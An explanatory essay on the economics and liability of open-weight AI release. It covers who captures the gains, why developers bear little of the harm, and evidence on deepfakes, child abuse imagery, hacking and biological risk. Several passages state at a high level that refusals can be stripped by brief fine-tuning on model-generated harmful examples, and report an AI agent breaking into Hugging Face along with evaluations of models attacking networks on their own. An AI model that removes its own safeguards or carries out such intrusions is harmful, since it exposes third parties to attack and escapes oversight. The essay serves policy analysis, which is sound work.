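# Costs of open-weight AI release that the developer does not bear

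## The argument and the terms it uses

Open-weight release means publishing an AI model's parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have all released models this way. A company that does so can gain customers, staff and a better reputation. If a stranger later uses a copy to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear the loss, and the company may never learn that its model was used. One argument is that because companies gain from release while others bear such losses, companies publish too many dangerous models or take too little care when publishing them. Opponents of this argument say that release also does a great deal of good that nobody pays the company for, and that this good outweighs the harm to others.

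### Publishing weights and hosting a model

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) ranks the ways of sharing a model from fully closed to fully open. A company may keep the model to itself, offer it through an app, or offer it through an API, an interface through which other people's software sends requests. It may also let customers fine-tune the model through the API, which means training it further on their own examples. In all these cases, users do not receive the weights. The decisive step is posting the weights for download. Most models that people call "open source" are more accurately called "open-weight", because the developer releases the weights but withholds the training data and code.

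The releasing developer is the company or institute that trained a model and published its weights. A derivative model is one that somebody else makes by modifying those weights.

A developer that hosts its own model controls access to the weights. It can therefore search for suspicious patterns of use, verify who a customer is before unlocking some capabilities, and close accounts, as Ramakrishnan (2026) notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Once the weights are published, the developer can do none of this to people who run their own copies. They may run the model on a machine at home, on rented cloud computers or through a firm that specialises in hosting other companies' models. By default, the developer can't see the traffic in any of these cases, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Tse, Galeev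 and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, agree that developers can neither detect abuse of open-weight models nor trace it to a source. Their view is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open weights itself.

A developer cannot take back an open-weight model after publishing it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats publication as the critical boundary. Before publication, the developer can update filters, revoke access or switch the system off, but afterwards it cannot do any of this to the copies. Websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where most people find models, can delete a listing, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users. But copies already downloaded remain, and their owners can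 share them. If the developer publishes a corrected version, the correction reaches only those who choose to install it.

Safeguards are also weaker when the weights are open. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, then add filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the filters. Removing the trained refusals takes some skill, but Tse and colleagues report that further training on a small number of harmful examples can do it, and that an attacker can get the original model to write those examples. Most users would not need that skill, because one competent team can remove the refusals and upload the modified model for others to use.

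The contrast with hosting has limits. People also get round the safeguards of hosted models, by prompting or by fine-tuning through the API. And not everyone who may download a model can run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, but recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run them. The developer's loss of control is also part of the appeal for legitimate users. A clinic or a bank, for example, can run the model without sending confidential records to anyone.

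### Externality, negligence and strict liability

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker and that no price reflects. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) gives the textbook example of an aluminium firm whose smelter pollutes the air. The firm and its customer agree on a price without counting what the pollution costs the neighbours, so the firm makes more aluminium than it would if it had to pay for the damage. Externalities can also be positive, as when neighbours enjoy a garden that somebody else tends. An uncaptured benefit of an open-weight release is value that the release creates for others and that the developer is not paid for.

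*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the idea to the release of models that make hacking easier. It argues that the costs fall mainly on victims and institutions, and that companies do not fully count these costs when deciding on release and access. Bengio and colleagues similarly judge that AI developers in general bear only some of the potential cost of the risks.

The usual remedy is to make whoever causes the cost pay for it. A government can do this with a tax if it can measure the damage in advance, as it can for a tonne of carbon dioxide. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, doubts that anyone could set such a tax for AI, because nobody can say how much risk a laboratory's decision adds. He prefers to let victims sue after they are harmed.

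Such suits belong to tort law, which lets people claim compensation for a wrong done to them. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains in its glossary that the victim needs no contract with the defendant. This matters because the victim of a cyberattack has usually never dealt with the company whose model the attacker used.

Under negligence law, a person is liable only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none either, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost because the tug lacked one. Common practice in an industry is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but not proof of it.

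Under strict liability, a person pays for the harm they cause whether or not they took care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour whose dynamite sends rubble onto a passer-by and a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand. Both owe compensation even if they took sensible precautions. The law treats these activities as "abnormally dangerous", meaning they are uncommon and put others at serious risk even when done carefully.

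The tiger also shows the difference between care level and activity level. The owner's care level is how strong a cage he builds, and his activity level is how many tigers he keeps, if any. A court applying negligence will mostly ask whether the cage was strong enough. Under strict liability, the owner pays for every bite, so he also has reason to consider how many tigers to keep and whether to keep one at all. For a developer, care includes testing a model and removing dangerous material from its training data, and activity is the decision to publish weights.

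### The four steps

The argument that developers release too freely has this form:

1. The releasing developer captures real gains from publishing weights.
2. The release adds harm, and most of that harm falls on other people.
3. The law charges the developer with little of it.
4. So developers release too much, or with too little care.

Step 2 concerns marginal harm, which is harm from this release that would not have occurred with the tools already available. If a fraudster would have written the same letters with last year's downloadable model, the new model adds no marginal harm. Kapoor and colleagues made this the test for open models in 2024 and found that existing research mostly failed to apply it. Bengio and colleagues point out a weakness in the test, which is that a series of releases can add a lot of risk even if each one adds only a little.

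Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to cause harm. The developer might still be held responsible, so step 3 uses the word "little" rather than "none".

Step 4 follows from the other three only with a further premise, that the harm to others exceeds the developer's gain and the uncaptured benefits combined. Otherwise, the release does not leave society worse off. Commey allows for errors in both directions. A company may publish weights to establish a technical standard or undercut a rival's product while misuse harms strangers, and a company that earns its money from hosted access may withhold weights that would have done more good than harm.

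### What the developer counts

Commey writes the payoff of a private laboratory as

U = π − χJ

Here π is the profit from a given release policy, and J is the total future harm that follows from it, with later harm discounted. If H(t) is the expected harm at time t and ρ is the discount rate, then J = ∫ e^(−ρt) H(t) dt, taken from the moment of release onwards. The internalised share, χ (chi), is the fraction of expected harm to others that the developer expects to pay for. The developer treats other people's losses as its own when χ = 1 and ignores them when χ = 0. Damage to reputation is counted in π, because a scandal that drives customers away lowers profit.

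Suppose the alternative to release is to keep the model hosted, and let π and J stand for the extra profit and the extra harm that come from publishing. The developer publishes if π is greater than χJ. With B for the uncaptured benefits, publication does net damage if J is greater than π + B. The argument is about releases that meet both conditions:

χJ < π < J − B

A small χ widens this range, and a large B narrows it or closes it.

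Commey treats χ as a single number. For harm pursued through the courts, χ is the product of three factors, one for each thing that must happen before the developer pays.

*Someone must trace the harm to the model.* The developer has no logs of what people do with their copies. Tse and colleagues describe watermarks and fingerprints that might link an output or a derivative model to its origin, but people can remove them with some effort. Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace than climate harms, but this seems more likely to hold for hosted models than for downloaded ones.

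*A court must then hold the developer liable.* Weil thinks this is plausible in some cases. Before Meta published its Llama 4 model, he considered a scenario in which terrorists used a modified version of it to build a biological weapon, and judged that Meta might be held liable. He saw no prospect of liability if the published weights helped Chinese laboratories catch up and OpenAI responded by rushing out an unsafe system.

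*The developer must be able to pay.* A bankrupt company pays only part of what a court awards. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. Weil adds that a large enough catastrophe might leave no working courts to award damages.

An invented example puts numbers to this. A developer expects to gain $200m by publishing the weights of a model, and the release will cause expected harm to others of $500m. There is a 20% chance that anyone traces a given harm to the model, a 20% chance that a court then holds the developer liable, and the developer could pay half of the damages. So

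χ = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%

The developer counts 2% of $500m, which is $10m, against a gain of $200m. Its payoff is $190m, so it releases the weights. If it had counted the whole $500m, it would have faced a loss of $300m and withheld them. The example assumes for now that uncaptured benefits are zero.

None of the three factors is especially low, but their product is still tiny. In practice, the factors would vary from one harm to another. A developer could easily pay for a fraud of a few thousand dollars, but hardly anyone would trace the fraud to a particular model. If an attack shut down a power grid, investigators might well identify the model, but the damages would exceed everything the developer owns. The χ of a whole release is an average over such cases, weighted by the size of the harm. It is also a forecast, because the decision to release depends on what the developer expects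 to pay on the day it publishes, whatever the courts do later.

A low χ also weakens the developer's incentive to take care. Tse and colleagues consider filtering hazardous material out of training data one of the most durable protections available for open weights. Suppose, in the same example, that filtering would cost the developer $20m and halve the expected harm from $500m to $250m. Society would avoid $250m of harm, but the developer, which counts 2% of the harm, would save only $5m. Even if filtering satisfied every court and removed all of the developer's legal exposure, it would save the developer only $10m, half of what it costs. With filtering, the remaining $250m of harm would still exceed the $200m gain, so more care would not by itself have justified the release.

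## What the developer gains by releasing weights

The developer in the invented example expected to gain $200m by publishing its weights, although anyone could then download the model for free. A real company would have to earn the money some other way. Economists have studied the same puzzle in ordinary software, where companies have long given away valuable programs. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) reviews this research and finds one leading explanation, that the free program attracts users to the company's paid products.

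### Where the gain comes from

Two products are complements if people want more of one when the other gets cheaper, as with printers and ink. A company that sells ink gains from cheap printers, whoever makes them. The clearest case in AI is models and the chips they run on. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia each published over 200 new open models between January and August 2026, more than anyone else. Someone who downloads an Nvidia model pays nothing for it but needs chips to run it.

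Meta's complement is advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in one quarter, most of it through Facebook and Instagram, according to PPC Land, an advertising trade publication. Meta can use better AI in those products without selling a model. Habibi cites 2023 remarks in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he wanted to build generative AI into every Meta product and did not expect the company's Llama models to bring in "a large amount of revenue in the near term". A company in this position also loses little if free models push down the price of AI, unlike one that depends on selling access to models.

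Alibaba earns money more directly, by running its own free models for paying customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Qwen3-32B. Anyone may download it and use it commercially, but Alibaba's cloud business also charges customers to fine-tune it and run it on dedicated machines. IBM does much the same with its Granite models. The free download lets people try the model, and some of them would rather pay than maintain the machines themselves. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba sells Qwen this way to companies in Southeast Asia and Africa, among other places, which gives it a reach that many rivals lack.

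Outsiders also work on a published model at no charge to the developer. Much of this work is packaging. By August 2026, Hugging Face held 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format that helps people run models on their own computers. The Qwen team had published only 54 of them, according to The AI Wire. The other conversions bring Qwen to more people but do not make the underlying model more capable.

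Habibi tried to measure whether release also leads to new research. In February 2023, Meta made LLaMA, the first of the Llama models, available to researchers. Habibi excluded Meta's staff and compared the weekly GitHub activity of about 6,400 people who had worked on language-model papers with that of about 4,800 contributors to software unrelated to AI. After the release, the language-model researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the other group, depending on the method and the period.

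This is suggestive, but Habibi is careful about calling it cause and effect because the two groups were already on different trends, OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks later, and he had no data on who used LLaMA. When he used only data from before GPT-4's release, the increase was smaller but still clear. Even if LLaMA caused the whole increase, Meta gains only from the results it can use, and its rivals can read the same papers.

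A model that many people build on can become a technical standard. Toolmakers write software for it, engineers learn its quirks, and the developer's next model works easily with what they have already built. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivative models of Qwen. That was 4.7 times as many as Llama had, and people were adding about 180 to 210 a day. Alibaba's figure, reported by Rai, is more than 300,000. Hugging Face counts only models published on its site, and neither number measures how many businesses use Qwen or what they pay Alibaba.

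Few developers reach that position. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes adoption of the 2025 models from Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot as quite limited. According to The AI Wire, models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads on Hugging Face, and those with over 100 billion for only 1%. Downloads understate the use of large models, because a hosting company can download one once and serve thousands of customers. Still, a developer could probably become a standard by publishing small models and keeping its most capable one closed. It may therefore gain much less from also publishing the most capable model, which is usually the one that worries people, than Alibaba's totals suggest.

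Release may help with hiring too. Engineers elsewhere get to know the company's models, and the company can see who does good work with them. Researchers who want credit for their work may prefer an employer that publishes it. Habibi's data do not show whether Meta hired any of the people who became more active after LLaMA. Any such advantage seems to have limits. After more than two years of Llama releases, Meta still spent heavily on its new Superintelligence Labs, including to bring in the head of Scale AI (Fortune, 2026).

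Developers also gain reputation by releasing weights. A business that builds on a hosted model depends on the developer's prices and on the developer staying in business. With the weights, it can keep running the model even if the developer raises its prices or goes out of business. Xu and colleagues describe an open letter of July 2026 in which model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued that open weights help customers avoid lock-in and keep control of what they build. Some licences also require large commercial users to credit the developer. According to IntuitionLabs, Moonshot's Kimi K2 licence requires this once a product has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

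Companies also seek goodwill from governments. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg called for lower US barriers to open models, as a way to compete with China, on the same day in August 2026 that Meta released one. A company whose models look like a national asset may face lighter regulation. If the same goodwill also weakened liability law, release would both raise the developer's profit and lower χ, its internalised share of the harm.

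### When a company that uses its own model should publish it

Habibi's economic model explains why some companies publish and others do not. He imagines software applications spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with those nearest 0 getting the most out of a language model. One technology company owns all the applications from 0 to m, so m measures its size. Independent producers own the rest. An application at position x earns

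profit = e^(−γx) (qk)^α − k − P

Here q is the quality of the language model, k is the computing power spent on using it, and P is the licence fee, which is zero for an open model. The term with γ makes the model less useful further along the line, and α, which is less than 1 in his calculations, makes each extra unit of computing less valuable than the one before.

The company starts with a model at least as good as the best open one. In each period, it either publishes its model for good or keeps it closed for one more period. If it publishes, it gives up all licence fees, but everybody's use then improves the model:

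next period's quality = q + ψK(own) + φK(others)

K is the total computing power each side uses, while ψ and φ measure how well that computing power turns into improvements. If the company keeps the model closed, it collects fees from outsiders but loses the last term. If independent producers choose the free rival instead, they improve it, which makes the company's model harder to sell later.

The first result is that the company publishes its weights if its lead over the best open model is below a threshold, and otherwise stays closed because a large lead lets it charge a good price. A company that stays closed still charges less than would maximise its immediate revenue, to keep customers from moving to the open rival and improving it.

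The second result is that companies with a moderate share of the applications have the most to gain from publishing their models. A company with very few applications has little use for a faster-improving model, so it prefers to sell access. A company that owns nearly every application doesn't need outsiders, because its own use already provides most of the improvement. Habibi argues that even the largest technology companies are in the middle group. In his patent data, IBM's applications on language generation covered 25% of the technical categories found in such patents, Microsoft's covered 12% and Meta's covered 11%.

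He also checked the predictions against 86 models with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning scored out of 100. For every ten points by which a model beat the best open one, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release its weights. Companies were less likely to release weights than other organisations, so profit is not the only motive. But Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 20 percentage points more likely to release them than other companies. That group has only three companies, so Meta's habits could account for much of the difference.

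Habibi's model assumes that outside work flows back into the original, but fine-tuning a copy does not change the developer's weights. The developer has to find the useful ideas and put them into its next AI model. If φ is small enough, the company in Habibi's calculations never publishes. Habibi's model also leaves out any income from hosting an AI model after publishing it, which may be why it fits some recent companies badly. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax have far fewer products of their own than Meta does, so they should prefer to sell access, yet they publish some of the largest open models in the world. They may do so because their lead over other open models is small, or because the downloads bring customers to their hosted services.

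In Habibi's model, a company benefits from a thriving open-source community when its lead is small and from a weak one when its lead is large. Its position on regulating open models may therefore depend on how far ahead it is. Its safety concerns could still be correct and sincere, but this possible influence is a reason to judge them on the evidence.

### When a company that sells hosting should be more open

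Xu and colleagues study a developer that earns money from hosting, in a version of their model dated November 2026. Their example is a company that builds an application on Qwen and pays Alibaba to run it. The developer first chooses a high or low fee, w, and a level of openness, η. Openness here covers documentation, tools and licence terms as well as weights. The customer then decides how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the model, and more effort means a better application and more use. Its cost in the first period is

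cQ² / (1 + η)

where c scales the cost of adaptation. More openness makes the model cheaper to adapt.

In the second period, a rival arrives and offers the low fee. Two things now affect whether the customer leaves. The developer's earlier openness makes the rival's model easier to adapt too, because the customer can reuse public tools and knowledge. This divides the cost of switching by 1 + η. But the customer has also learned how to work with the original model, and that experience divides the cost of staying by 1 + kQ, where k measures how strongly experience with one model lowers later costs. Everything else is equal if both developers charge the low fee and are fully open in the second period. So the customer stays if

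kQ ≥ η

that is, if what it has learned is worth at least as much as what the developer has given away.

This leaves the developer with three sensible strategies, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. The table applies their formulas to parameters from one of their examples, in which openness is at most 1.5. The units are arbitrary.

| Strength of learning, k | Best strategy | First fee | Openness | First-period use | Second period | Developer's total revenue |
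|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Customer leaves | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Customer stays | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.1 | Customer stays | 9.0 |

If experience counts for little, the developer can't keep the customer at a reasonable price, so it opens up completely, charges a high fee while it can and lets the customer leave. If experience counts for more, the developer holds back information to make leaving harder. If it counts for even more, the developer cuts its fee and opens up again, because heavy use now creates a habit that is hard to break. A very open developer may therefore expect either to lose its customers or to keep them.

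Forcing developers to be open can therefore also cause an overall loss. Under full openness, a developer that would have chosen Dominate can no longer keep the customer, so it raises the fee at once. Adaptation may then fall in the first period, even though the model is easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues find that the overall loss disappears in some cases, such as when customers can take enough of their experience with them to a rival.

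Their model assumes that the customer buys hosting from the developer. It leaves out customers who run the weights themselves or pay another company to host them, both of which are easy once the weights are public. It therefore describes how openness can be profitable when the developer keeps control of hosting, and probably overstates the profit when others can compete for that business.

Neither model includes harm to strangers. The company in Habibi's model maximises its own profit, and Xu and colleagues add up the gains of developers, the customer and users. Both models therefore describe what a developer would do if χ in the earlier formula were zero.

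### Meta's change of course

Meta released Llama in 2023, first to researchers and then under a licence that allowed commercial use. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* includes Zuckerberg's later argument that opening any one model would not give away a massive advantage in such a competitive field. His argument is close to Habibi's threshold, because a company with a small lead has little to lose by publishing.

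In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its Superintelligence Labs, without publishing its weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes this as a clean break from Llama, which had received a middling reaction. Zuckerberg said at the time that open models would follow. On 10 August, Meta released the weights of a less powerful model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

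Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). By then it had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it meant to keep proprietary (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

Meta's stated reasons are mostly public-spirited. Zuckerberg said in August that open models empower people and prevent a centralisation of power that could harm safety and the economy, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Meta also had a commercial reason. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes the essay he published that day as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic.

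The order of events fits Habibi's account fairly well. Meta sold access to its new model while that model was its best, and published a version about six months after the first launch, once Meta had something better to sell. Other companies divide their models similarly. Xu and colleagues note that OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025 and kept its flagships closed, and Habibi found that Google published smaller models but kept its largest ones closed. These companies would presumably publish their flagships if doing so always benefited them.

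### What release costs the developer

One objection to the premise that developers gain by releasing weights is that doing so gives away the product. Llama won Meta influence, but Fortune notes that rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. Seven other platforms, including Groq and Together AI, began offering Muse Spark Open the day Meta published it. Customers could also avoid hosting fees by running the model themselves, because two Apple desktop computers with enough memory can hold all of it.

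Meta also gives up user data when it releases weights, because it gets no prompts or answers from people who run their own copies. Meta charges customers much less for the hosted Muse Spark 1.2 if they let it train on their prompts and the model's answers, according to Vercel, which resells access to the model. The data must be worth something to Meta for it to offer this discount.

Published weights can also help a competitor build its own model. Xu and colleagues point to a model that DeepSeek made by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and released under its own name. Alibaba could count this as proof that Qwen had become a standard, but a customer might easily choose DeepSeek's version over Alibaba's.

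Developers can limit some of these losses through licence terms. Meta says the commercial terms for Muse Spark Open let "many developers" use it for free, though presumably not all can. Moonshot requires companies that sell hosted models and take in more than $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially. IntuitionLabs notes that a company's internal use is exempt. Such terms let small users spread the model while the developer bargains with the hosting companies most able to take its customers. Commercial terms may also make it easier to argue that products liability, the law on defective goods, applies to the model.

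The objection shows that the gain varies a lot between companies and may be small for many of them. It is also likely short-lived. A developer earns most from a model while it is among the best, which may last only months, but people can misuse copies for years. Some of that later misuse would have happened anyway with newer models, so the marginal harm also shrinks over time, though perhaps not at the same speed.

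A developer with little to gain from publishing will still publish if it expects to pay even less for the harm. The developer in the invented example expected to pay $10m of the $500m in harm to others. It would still publish if its gain were $11m instead of $200m. The net loss to society would then be $489m instead of $300m, again leaving aside benefits the developer does not capture.

But a developer that would gain little from releasing the weights is much easier to deter. One that stood to gain $11m would withhold them if it expected to pay for more than 2.2% of the harm, while one that stood to gain $200m would do so only if it expected to pay for more than 40%.

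## What harm a release adds, and who bears it

In the invented example, publishing the weights added $500m of expected harm to others. That figure excludes harm that would have happened anyway, which in practice is the hardest part to estimate. Criminals already have image editors, hacking tools and other AI models before any given release, and will get better ones afterwards.

### How to tell what a release adds

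Kapoor and colleagues' test for marginal harm has six steps. The analyst first names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then establishes how much of this harm already happens without open models and how well existing defences cope with it. The remaining steps are to look for evidence that open models add to the harm, assess how easily people could defend against the addition, and state what is still uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies against the test and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six showed on its own that open models had increased the risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

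The harm a release adds depends on what the release is compared with. One possible comparison is a hosted version of the same model, whose safeguards can also fail. CAISI (2026), a US government centre that evaluates AI models, and its British counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 while it was available only through Moonshot's own service. The safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from trying to break into computer systems. For an attacker who already had an account, the later release of the weights added little new ability, but it did add secrecy and remove the risk that Moonshot would close the account.

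What a release adds also differs from one attacker to another. Commey models this by giving each group a rate, λ, at which its members find a substitute if the developer withholds the model. If the model is worth q to them, then at time t the release has added an expected

ΔC = q e^(−λt)

The exponential term is the probability that attackers would still have no substitute. Commey uses an illustrative λ of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, which can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries. For them, the release adds 39% of q after one year and 15% after two. Opportunists have no such options, so Commey suggests that their λ may be close to zero, in which case the release adds nearly the whole of q. That estimate seems too high when several companies publish similar models, because an opportunist can wait for the next one. A release still plausibly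 helps weak attackers more than strong ones.

A hypothetical example illustrates Bengio and colleagues' objection about a series of releases. Suppose each new model raises the number of successful frauds by 5% above the level that existing tools allow. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but after ten releases there are 63% more successful frauds than before the first. The baseline for the tenth model already includes the extra fraud from the previous nine models, some of which the same developer may have released.

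This is a strong objection to approving every release whose marginal harm falls below some threshold, but a weaker one to measuring marginal harm. The ten increases, each measured from the level before it, add up to the full 63%, so if each developer paid for its own increase, all the harm would be counted.

### Sexual images made without consent

The evidence that people used open weights is clearest for sexual images. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied Civitai, a website where people share image models. They found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity". Almost all were meant to produce realistic pictures of a particular person, and most were derivative models. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times by the end of 2024.

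Hawkins and colleagues also looked closely at models built on Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, and Flux, from Black Forest Labs. They identified 2,083 that depicted real people, and 96% of these depicted women. Most of the popular ones on Civitai depicted actors and musicians, but more than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models had tags referring to Instagram. One of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

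These figures count models, so they don't measure how many people are depicted or how many images exist. Anyone who downloads a model can make as many images with it as they like. One user uploaded 975 of the models. Not every model was meant for sexual images. Only 14.5% had the tag "sexy", although uploaders have a reason to hide what a model is for, because Civitai bans sexual depictions of real people. The figures also exclude models that people trade privately.

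Some of this harm is older than open models. People made fake sexual images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Kapoor and colleagues still judged that open models add considerable harm. Once someone has adapted a model to depict a particular woman, people with no editing skill can use it, and the original developer cannot make them keep the model's filters.

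The release of Flux in August 2024 helps show what harm one more model adds, because Stable Diffusion was already free to download. The number of new "Celebrity" models on Civitai jumped that month and had reached almost 2,400 a month by December. About 29% of the Flux models that Hawkins and colleagues examined depicted real people, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion models. This suggests that Flux added harm rather than simply replacing Stable Diffusion, but it does not prove it, because adapting models was also getting cheaper and more uploads do not necessarily mean more victims.

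Children are among the victims. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that tracks down images of child sexual abuse, found 6,310 AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). Some showed children under two. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which the charity recorded age and gender. A separate count for 2025 that includes videos came to 8,029, up 14% from 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

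These totals depend partly on how hard the charity searches, and a count of images doesn't show which models produced them. Open models probably account for a good share, because hosted services usually filter such requests, while people can remove the filters from their own copies of open models. The size of that share is unclear.

Report Remove, a British service, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed someone had faked a sexual image of them. It received 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have come from ordinary editing software.

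The victims bear most of the harm. They suffer distress and sometimes extortion, and they have to get the images taken down from one website after another. Charities, schools and police forces pay for much of the response. Kapoor and colleagues warned that AI-generated images of child abuse could overwhelm police resources, which would also harm children whom the police might otherwise have found. There is little money to recover from the people who adapt the models. The makers of the "Celebrity" models on Civitai had received about $1,500 in tips in total.

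### Fraud and cyberattack

Fraud and cyberattacks harm people who lose their savings, companies that lose data and patients whose hospital cannot open its records. Banks and insurers cover some of the losses and pass part of the cost on to their other customers.

Bengio and colleagues report that criminals use AI for scams and blackmail and that groups linked to governments use it in cyberattacks. But they found little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. Much of the evidence on cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own security reports. Developers cannot see how people use downloaded copies, so a shortage of reports about open models is only weak evidence that their misuse is rare.

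The newest open model probably adds little to the harm from written scams. Models that people downloaded years ago already write fluent letters, and email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.

The case for marginal harm is stronger for hacking, and it has grown since 2024. That year, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk as low for one kind of hacking, the automated search for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for it, and defenders could use the same tools with better access to their own systems. In their rating, they assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

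Models have improved a lot since then. CAISI and its British counterpart had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the best open model until then, reached step 11. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given initial access. The simulated attack was easier than many real ones, because nobody was defending the network and its designers had built in a way through.

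These results show what an open model can do, but not how much harm people have done with one. The two are easy to confuse, as a well-documented break-in shows. In July 2026, an AI agent got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later identified the main cause as an internal research model that it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Commey describes how Hugging Face analysed the attacker's commands with an open model, GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines because commercial hosted models had refused the task. A tally of incidents involving open models would include this break-in, although no open weights caused the harm.

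Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that critics have exaggerated the danger. In April 2026, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos alarmed many people, and some predicted disaster if criminals got hold of the model. Lambert considers GLM-5.3, a later open model, about as capable. More than a month after its weights came out, he saw little public evidence that much had changed.

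Many serious software flaws then came to light in October, in the programming language PHP and elsewhere. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He expects more attacks and a costly period of adjustment, and thinks "fine" may have been the wrong word for it.

Lambert's observation counts against predictions of immediate collapse. It is weaker evidence about smaller harms, because victims may take months to discover a break-in and may never learn which model the attacker used. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on a web browser in a research demonstration. Lambert points out that a criminal would still need to take further steps to hurt anyone with such an attack.

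Preventing attacks also costs money. Software makers have to fix flaws faster, and every business that uses the software has to install the fixes, even if no attack follows. Only part of this cost comes from open weights, because closed models find flaws too. Small organisations may struggle most. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who points out that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

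A developer can reduce the harm from a model before releasing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. The release therefore still made much more hacking ability available than the previous one, though less than it would have without the removal.

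### Biological misuse

The concern about biology is that a model could help someone without specialist training make a dangerous pathogen. So far this is a forecast. The victims could be anywhere, including in countries that had no say in the release. Governments already pay for some protection, such as vaccine stockpiles and systems that detect outbreaks early. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen requests for dangerous sequences.

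In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies that found language models were not significantly better than the internet as a source of relevant information. They added that information might not be the main obstacle. The evidence has since become more worrying. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Publishing the weights would let people remove such safeguards.

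Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it further trained them for harmful purposes, as an attacker might, and reported that the resulting models stayed below its threshold for high capability. This is a better test than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests, because it measures what an attacker could get from the weights. But it covers only the modifications that OpenAI tried, and people may find more effective ones for as long as copies of the model are available.

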